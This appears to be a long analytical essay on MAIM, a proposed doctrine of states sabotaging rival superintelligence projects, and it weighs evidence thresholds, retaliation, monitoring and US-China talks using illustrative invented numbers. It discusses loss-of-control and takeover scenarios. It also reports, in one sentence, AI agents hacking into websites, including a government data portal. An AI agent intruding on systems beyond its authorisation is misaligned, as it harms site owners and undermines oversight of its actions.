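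Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists and from employees who might leak them, but they don't want American companies to try to shut out the most capable foreign spies, because the effort would drive away Chinese researchers and make sabotage more likely. An outsider would have to tell whether a laboratory had tightened its security against thieves or against foreign governments, even though many of the precautions would be the same.

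Fortified data centers may be better evidence, because few companies would bury one without a special reason, but a threat of sabotage gives them such a reason. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its project while refusing to negotiate or open it to scrutiny, other states would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". Suppose that without a threat of sabotage, 40 percent of bids for dominance but only 2 percent of commercial laboratories would fortify their sites. Fortification would then raise a 5 percent suspicion to 51 percent. If the threat raised those shares to 80 and 40 percent, fortification would raise the suspicion only to about 10 percent. By publicizing the threat, governments would weaken one of the few signs that could distinguish the two kinds of project.

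### The CNAS report of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how this would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It does not forecast whether or when AGI will arrive.

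The report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to work out at what point, and how, it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also recommends closer tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes interprets China's intentions through four "lenses" and concludes that its approach to AGI is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. The Brookings article also describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game" from the American race to AGI. An American government that accepted this account would be uncertain even about the aim of a Chinese project.

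Stokes also thinks that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to put the technology to work in its economy and armed forces at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. This weakens the third belief. The report divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. But it notes that the phases may blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. A plan to intervene when China was "on the cusp" would then have no clear starting point.

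News coverage focused on the most violent option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report as discussing sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and as calling physical attacks the "final option" and the one with "the most escalation risk". One of the quoted passages refers to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", so Stokes may have been listing options for whichever country was behind, the United States or China, rather than advising an attack on China as the headline implies.

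Stokes addressed evidence more directly at the launch event. According to a South China Morning Post account reproduced by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Deciding this in advance would make it harder for officials to lower their standard of proof in a crisis because they already wanted to act.

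RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises could serve as a model. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the series, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis. An exercise on intervention would best test how players use evidence if they had to decide before learning whether the Chinese project was what it seemed, and if in some rounds it was an ordinary business.

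The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded angrily in an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It warns that the global digital order will collapse if governments can label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. The editorial casts some doubt on Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that, as officials come to understand superintelligence, it will not be difficult for a state to justify disrupting a rival's project as self-defense. However, an editorial is not a statement of government policy.

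Officials have spoken in more general terms. Remler quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the "improper use" of AI could erode deterrence and be destabilizing. He was objecting to how a state might use AI, whereas under MAIM, states would act against a project before anyone had used its results. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

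### Whether rivals could see enough

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that each power would have to watch the other's AI development closely and would probably fail to do so. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and begins sabotage, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

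He gives several reasons to expect such errors besides the difficulty of counting chips. A breakthrough could be over before a rival understood it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites, so a rival would have a lot to watch. China might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was. The spying that MAIM depends on could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods, and the target couldn't easily tell which the agent had come to do.

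These problems reinforce each other. Each side may fear that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. It would only have to believe that the rival was nervous, even without good evidence that the rival was seeking dominance. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

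Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that fears advanced AI will cause human extinction, have focused on what would trigger sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) draws on an earlier analysis by David Abecassis to argue that deterrence needs clear red lines. Each must mark an activity that rivals can monitor, that they have clearly told each other about, and that is connected to the outcome they want to prevent. One example is training a model that reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks.

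"Unacceptable risk" fails this test, because nobody can monitor what a rival finds unacceptable. The cyber example is clearer but still hard to apply, because a rival can't test a model that its owner keeps private. The threshold might also cover commercial models, since Remler finds that the Chinese systems already on sale can contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

Barnett and Scher also say that a rival must be able to detect a forbidden project and respond to it in less than the "breakout time", which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes three months, a response takes one and breakout takes six, the rival has two months to check whether its first impression was right. If breakout takes only one month, the rival will be too late unless it acts on much earlier and weaker signs.

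Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening the breakout time by closing data centers or chip factories, as navies once scrapped ships under treaties. They think this might not be enough once AI systems can do AI research, because a state could then advance quickly even with limited equipment. States might have to delete those systems and could hardly prove that no copies remained. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, so they are not neutral judges of MAIM. But such an agreement would face much the same problem of detecting violations.

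### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in a September 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, which had also published Arnold's. Hendrycks is the publication's editor-in-chief, and the Center for AI Safety funds it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rivals would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without the doctrine, and that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would make their behavior more predictable. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects calm without MAIM. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defense, which would make mistaken sabotage easier to justify too.

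They also deny that MAIM lacks a red line, and point to the intelligence recursion. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. This is the best trigger proposed because it is based on an activity, so a government that used it wouldn't have to prove anyone's motives. A company that began a recursion purely for profit would create the same danger of losing control.

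A recursion would still be hard to see from outside. The definition excludes research in which AI only assists people, but both kinds of research may use the same chips in the same building, and a company could move gradually from one to the other. An observer would probably need an informant or an inspection to know whether people still directed the work. Much of the industry might also cross the line before long, since Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

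Abecassis objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If a recursion proved faster, they would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Earlier lines give more warning, but more harmless projects would cross them, just as more states with peaceful programs would cross a lower limit on uranium enrichment.

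Finally, they argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. No one has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly.

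In these examples, the response is uncertain, but everyone could recognize the event that would prompt it. If the power grid failed across half the country, the government might not know who was responsible, but it would know how much damage had been done. A state watching a foreign AI project, however, may be unsure whether the forbidden activity has happened at all. A vague threat can deter a rival that knows what it has done, but it doesn't help the state making the threat avoid a false alarm.

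Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage, but one reason the original paper gives for using covert methods is that the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults. A company that blamed its own equipment would repair the damage and carry on, and the attacker might take this as defiance.

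*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter military uses of AI as they appear, rather than try to slow anyone's progress toward AGI. A government that followed this strategy would still want to know what its rivals were building, but a wrong guess about a rival's purpose would be less likely to lead it to attack a harmless project. However, if MAIM's supporters are right about how fast a recursion could go, the government might find out too late that a threat was real.

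## Where the threshold falls for sabotaging an AI project

The threshold formula, p* = (K + B) / (eH + B), also applies to sabotaging an AI project. Here p is the probability that the project is a serious attempt at superintelligence that would succeed without interference. As before, H is the average harm of a neglected threat, e is the share of that harm that action prevents, and K is the cost of acting, including any retaliation. B is the extra cost of acting if the project was an ordinary business or would have failed anyway.

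Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers below are invented and the unit is arbitrary. They compare covert sabotage, such as tampering with a project's software, with a kinetic strike, meaning bombs or missiles aimed at its data centers.

| | K | B | e | p* if H = 100 | p* if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert sabotage** | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 21% | 2.5% |
| **Kinetic strike** | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 71% | 10% |

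On these numbers, a government that puts p at 15 percent should leave the project alone if it believes H is 100, but bomb it if it believes H is 1,000. It could reach either decision from the same satellite photographs and informants.

The threshold therefore varies mostly because of disagreement over the harm, H. A tenfold change in e would move the threshold as much as a tenfold change in H, because the two appear only as a product. But estimates of H could easily differ by more than tenfold, since some writers expect superintelligence to let one country overpower all the others and some expect it to spread like earlier technologies.

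Passing a threshold also doesn't make an option the best one. If H is 100 and p is 80 percent, a strike is above its 71 percent threshold and reduces the expected loss by 6, but covert sabotage reduces it by 7.1. The strike is better only when p is above 82 percent, or above 11 percent if H is 1,000.

### How much harm success would do

The two values of H could reflect different estimates of how likely the same catastrophe is. Suppose domination by a rival, or an AI that nobody controls, would do harm of 2,000. H is then 1,000 for someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of leading to one of these outcomes, and 100 for someone who thinks the chance is 5%.

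One reason to choose the lower figure is that a small lead may not be enough for domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Getting far enough ahead could be hard, because pushing the frontier forward may take more effort than catching up. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal that model. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

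Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that China stayed only about six months behind the United States in AI from 2022 to 2025. They also think a country could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack by a rival with better AI.

A country with a large lead would still have to turn it into power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. He notes that somebody would have to test its scientific discoveries and manufacture its inventions, which could take years. An article in Lawfare points out that even before the digital era, new weapons spread quickly to other capable countries, and that software is easier to copy.

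The usual reply is that AI systems doing AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but it should not reassure a rival, because losing control is one of the two catastrophes that make up H. Slow progress is more reassuring because it makes both catastrophes less likely.

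One of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises provides evidence that beliefs about H affect decisions. Participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Predd and colleagues report that players' views on the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether that advantage would last. No government has a test for this, so each would have to act on its own guess about H.

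### How much sabotage would prevent

Sabotage can damage a rival's equipment but leaves the rival's knowledge intact. Wildeford and Delaney note that the rival can rebuild a data center or move model training elsewhere. The rival might also spread the work across many sites or put it underground. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centers unnecessary for building models more capable than today's. They conclude that threats of sabotage could slow AI progress for a while but probably not stop it permanently.

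If sabotage only causes delay, e depends on the chance that the danger ends for some other reason during the delay, such as a treaty, better safety methods or the saboteur catching up. If that chance is 10 percent a year, an operation that delays the project by a year has an e of about 0.1, the figure in the table. One that delays it by three months has an e of about 0.025, which raises the threshold from 21 percent to 56 percent if H is 100, and from 2.5 percent to about 9 percent if H is 1,000.

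Safety researchers could make good use of a delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. But the saboteur would waste this benefit if it used the time to rush its own project. Its rival would be less likely to dominate it, but its own project might cause the loss of control it had feared from the rival's.

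Cyberattacks may not delay a project by even three months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even during wars between countries that are good at them. A well-funded project might also use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. Bombing is limited by the number of targets. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If a conventional strike had an e of 0.2 instead of 0.5, no probability would justify it at an H of 100, and the threshold at an H of 1,000 would be 23 percent.

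A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, replies that today's large projects all depend on concentrated computing power, which states can find and cripple. The commenter suggests that governments might agree to keep it concentrated. If they don't, e will fall as computing spreads out, and a government that fears a rival's project will have a reason to act early, while its evidence is still weak. Israel faced a similar deadline in 2007, when it wanted to bomb Syria's reactor before the reactor started running.

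### Retaliation

The thresholds for covert sabotage are low because its K is 0.5, which assumes that the victim won't retaliate seriously. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If the harm from a nuclear war is 1,000, a 1 percent chance that sabotage leads to one adds 10 to K. The threshold then rises from 2.5 percent to 12 percent if H is 1,000. If H is 100, no probability is high enough to justify sabotage.

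The K of 30 for a kinetic strike could consist of 10 for the strike and its ordinary consequences, plus 20 for a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. If that chance were 10 percent, K would be 110. The threshold for the strike would then be 25 percent at the higher H, and the strike could never be justified at the lower H. A small change in the risk of nuclear war can therefore affect the threshold as much as the dispute over superintelligence does.

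For this reason, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that. Identifying an attacker could also be hard, because advanced AI might imitate another country's coding style. The victim might then retaliate against an innocent country.

Better cybersecurity could make the situation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became too well protected to hack, threats would have to rely on missiles. They imagine a country firing on a data center because it wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced AI there. In the table, a government that believed H was 100 would then need a probability of 71 percent to act, up from 21 percent. It might accept the higher standard and wait, or it might find reasons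 to think that its evidence was good enough.

B is also likely to be large for a strike. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now see training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at a data center as outrageous. A country that mistakenly bombed a company that was only building chatbots would struggle to explain its suspicions.

### Whether there is time to look

A government that is unsure about a project can investigate before it acts. Suppose it puts p at 30 percent, and a three-month investigation would identify 80 percent of real bids for superintelligence and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless projects. If H is 100, investigating first is better than sabotaging at once unless a real bid has more than a 44 percent chance of succeeding during those three months.

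The answer then depends on how fast AI is improving. If success is equally likely at any time in the next two years, the chance that it comes within three months is 12.5 percent, so the government should investigate. If success is equally likely at any time in the next six months, that chance is 50 percent, so the government should act now. The slow, uneven progress Mazarr describes would leave plenty of time to investigate. MAIM's defenders expect a recursion to take months or years, a range wide enough that it could justify either choice.

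If H is 1,000, the speed of progress hardly matters. A report clearing the project would lower p only from 30 percent to about 9 percent, still well above the 2.5 percent threshold for covert sabotage. The investigation could change the decision only if it were far more reliable.

### The argument for and against deterrence

*Against racing to AGI* is the most even-handed of these critiques of MAIM. It mainly argues that countries would be acting against their own interests by racing to build AGI first, and it considers deterrence as one way to stop them.

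Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign scores to the outcomes for two countries. On the view they criticize, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reduce the score for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

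Even with the revised scores, racing is never worse than holding back. Both choices give 3 if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. A government unsure of its rival would therefore still have some reason to race. A threat of sabotage could remove that reason. If sabotage would lower a racing country's score by more than 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

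Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could have the benefit of providing time for safety research, new laws and negotiation. They think it deserves most consideration if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is close. They accept that deterrence could lead to nuclear war, but argue that a race could too, so only the risk deterrence adds beyond that of a race counts against it.

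Their main objection is that deterrence works only if both sides already believe in it. A country has to expect an attack if it goes too far, and there may always be an official or commander who hasn't heard about the arrangement. The point at which an attack becomes likely also keeps changing as AI improves.

A more speculative objection is that rivals who threaten each other would train their AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could teach the systems to seek power and make them harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that countries might do this anyway, and that slower progress would give researchers more time to fix the problem. They do not conclude whether deterrence would increase or reduce the danger overall. They prefer international agreements on safe development, backed by inspections and penalties such as severe economic sanctions.

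### What carries over from Iraq

Like Rumsfeld's case for the Iraq war, the public case for MAIM focuses on the danger of missing a real threat. The argument that a rival's AI is dangerous whether or not the rival keeps control of it doesn't account for projects that produce nothing more dangerous than a good chatbot. MAIM's proponents pay more attention to escalation than Rumsfeld did and propose ways to limit it. But that discussion mostly concerns K, and a government that sets a low threshold needs to think just as hard about B, because most of its targets may be harmless.

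An accused country might also face a burden of proof it cannot meet, as Iraq did. China and the United States would both find it hard to show that none of their companies or ministries had a secret copy of an AI model, since software is even easier to hide than anthrax.

The differences from the Iraq case mostly favor caution. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them, so a mistake could do far more harm than the Iraq war did. In 2003 the United States could set a low threshold without expecting Iraq to apply it to American laboratories. If the United States now decided that a 2.5 percent chance of a bid for superintelligence justified sabotage, China could use the same standard to justify sabotaging American companies.

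Private companies also do most AI development. Saddam Hussein could order Iraq's weapons programs to stop, but a government may not know what a company in its own country is doing, let alone have ordered it. This makes intent harder to establish. It also means that a worried rival can ask that government to inspect or restrain the company instead of sabotaging the project.

### Monitoring instead of guessing at intent

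Governments could try to get better evidence instead of deciding how much weak evidence to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and undeclared runs above that limit would be forbidden. Data centers would have to keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare them with lists of each country's chips. If the records and lists did not match, the body could ask to visit. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

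The advantage of this plan is that governments can judge a project by its conduct instead of its motives. Suppose monitors would catch an undeclared run in 60 percent of secret bids for superintelligence, and would wrongly report a breach by 1 percent of ordinary laboratories. A reported breach would raise a 5 percent suspicion to about 76 percent. No report would lower it to about 2 percent, just under the threshold for covert sabotage when H is 1,000, so even a very frightened government would then have a reason to leave the project alone. Without monitoring, signs such as large chip orders would raise the same suspicion only to about 10 percent.

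A company could declare a training run and still produce a dangerous system. Daley describes the purpose of declarations as warning, which is weaker than limiting what anyone may build. A rival would at least learn about the run earlier and could use the time to negotiate or prepare.

Daley uses the history of nuclear test bans to show how difficult even this could be. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

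Daley argues that with AI, solving one of these problems can make another worse. Detailed records give more assurance but may reveal how a company trains its models. If the records are kept vague to protect those secrets, doubts remain, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use them to demand more access. Better AI tools for analyzing the records would detect more cheating but also uncover more secrets.

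Monitoring could lower the threshold for a strike, because inspectors would learn where the chips are, and that information would help an attacker target them. If it raised a strike's e from 0.5 to 0.7, the strike's threshold would fall from 71 percent to 56 percent when H is 100. The agreement would still be worthwhile if it improved the evidence more than it helped an attacker.

The largest obstacle is that the leading country has to want the agreement. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expected a permanent lead would lose part of its advantage by warning its rival. But a permanent lead is also the main reason to believe that H is 1,000, so monitoring is hardest to negotiate when a government would attack on the weakest evidence.

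### Resilience

A country can also reduce H by making itself harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller include this in their AGI Rideout strategy, which aims to prevent a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. In the illustration, cutting H from 1,000 to 500 raises the threshold for covert sabotage from 2.5 percent to about 5 percent, and for a strike from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

Investing in resilience also requires less evidence about a rival than sabotage does. Protecting hospitals and power stations from cyberattack is useful even if the rival's AI project is harmless, so B is close to zero. If such a program cost 2, four times as much as the covert sabotage, and prevented a fifth of the harm, its threshold would be 10 percent at an H of 100 and 1 percent at an H of 1,000. Both thresholds are less than half the corresponding thresholds for sabotage.

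Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines these defenses with promises not to attack a rival's AI projects, better intelligence about those projects and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He points out that Cold War nuclear deterrence depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. MAIM instead requires that each side can destroy the other's AI projects, which he thinks would make both nervous and quick to attack.

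But his plan includes hiding and dispersing computing equipment, which makes his promises of openness harder to keep and would obstruct the monitoring that Daley describes. A rival that saw data centers being moved underground might conclude that it was losing its last chance to stop the project. Measures that protect the public, such as better cybersecurity and disaster planning, don't have this drawback.

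Resilience would help least against the threat that MAIM's supporters fear most, an AI vastly more capable than the people defending themselves. Better defenses might limit the damage from cyberattacks or an engineered disease, but nobody knows whether they would help against such an AI. Anyone who assigns most of H to that possibility will see less value in resilience than Frelinger and Mueller do.

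### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments began to discuss some of these risks in 2026. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

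Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not help either country judge whether the other's training run was a bid for dominance.

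The incident channel is more relevant to mistaken attacks. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

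A denial by phone would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The agents' records would be more convincing if the government could hand them over within hours. Even an unconvincing call might reduce K by giving both sides time to choose a milder response. Much depends on what counts as an incident, who answers at each end, and other details that the two governments had not made public before the Shenzhen meeting.

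Exchanging testing methods could reduce H by making accidents less likely, but it would do little about the fear of domination.

Neither country has agreed to limit or declare its training runs. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

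The United States is still trying to slow China's progress by less violent means. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls, like the sanctions on Iraq, are easier to reverse than an attack and so need less evidence, but they invite retaliation, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

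In early December, China announced export controls on certain robots, and Reuters reported that restrictions on some AI products would follow. Trump and Xi planned to meet again near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' report that relies on the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected topics.
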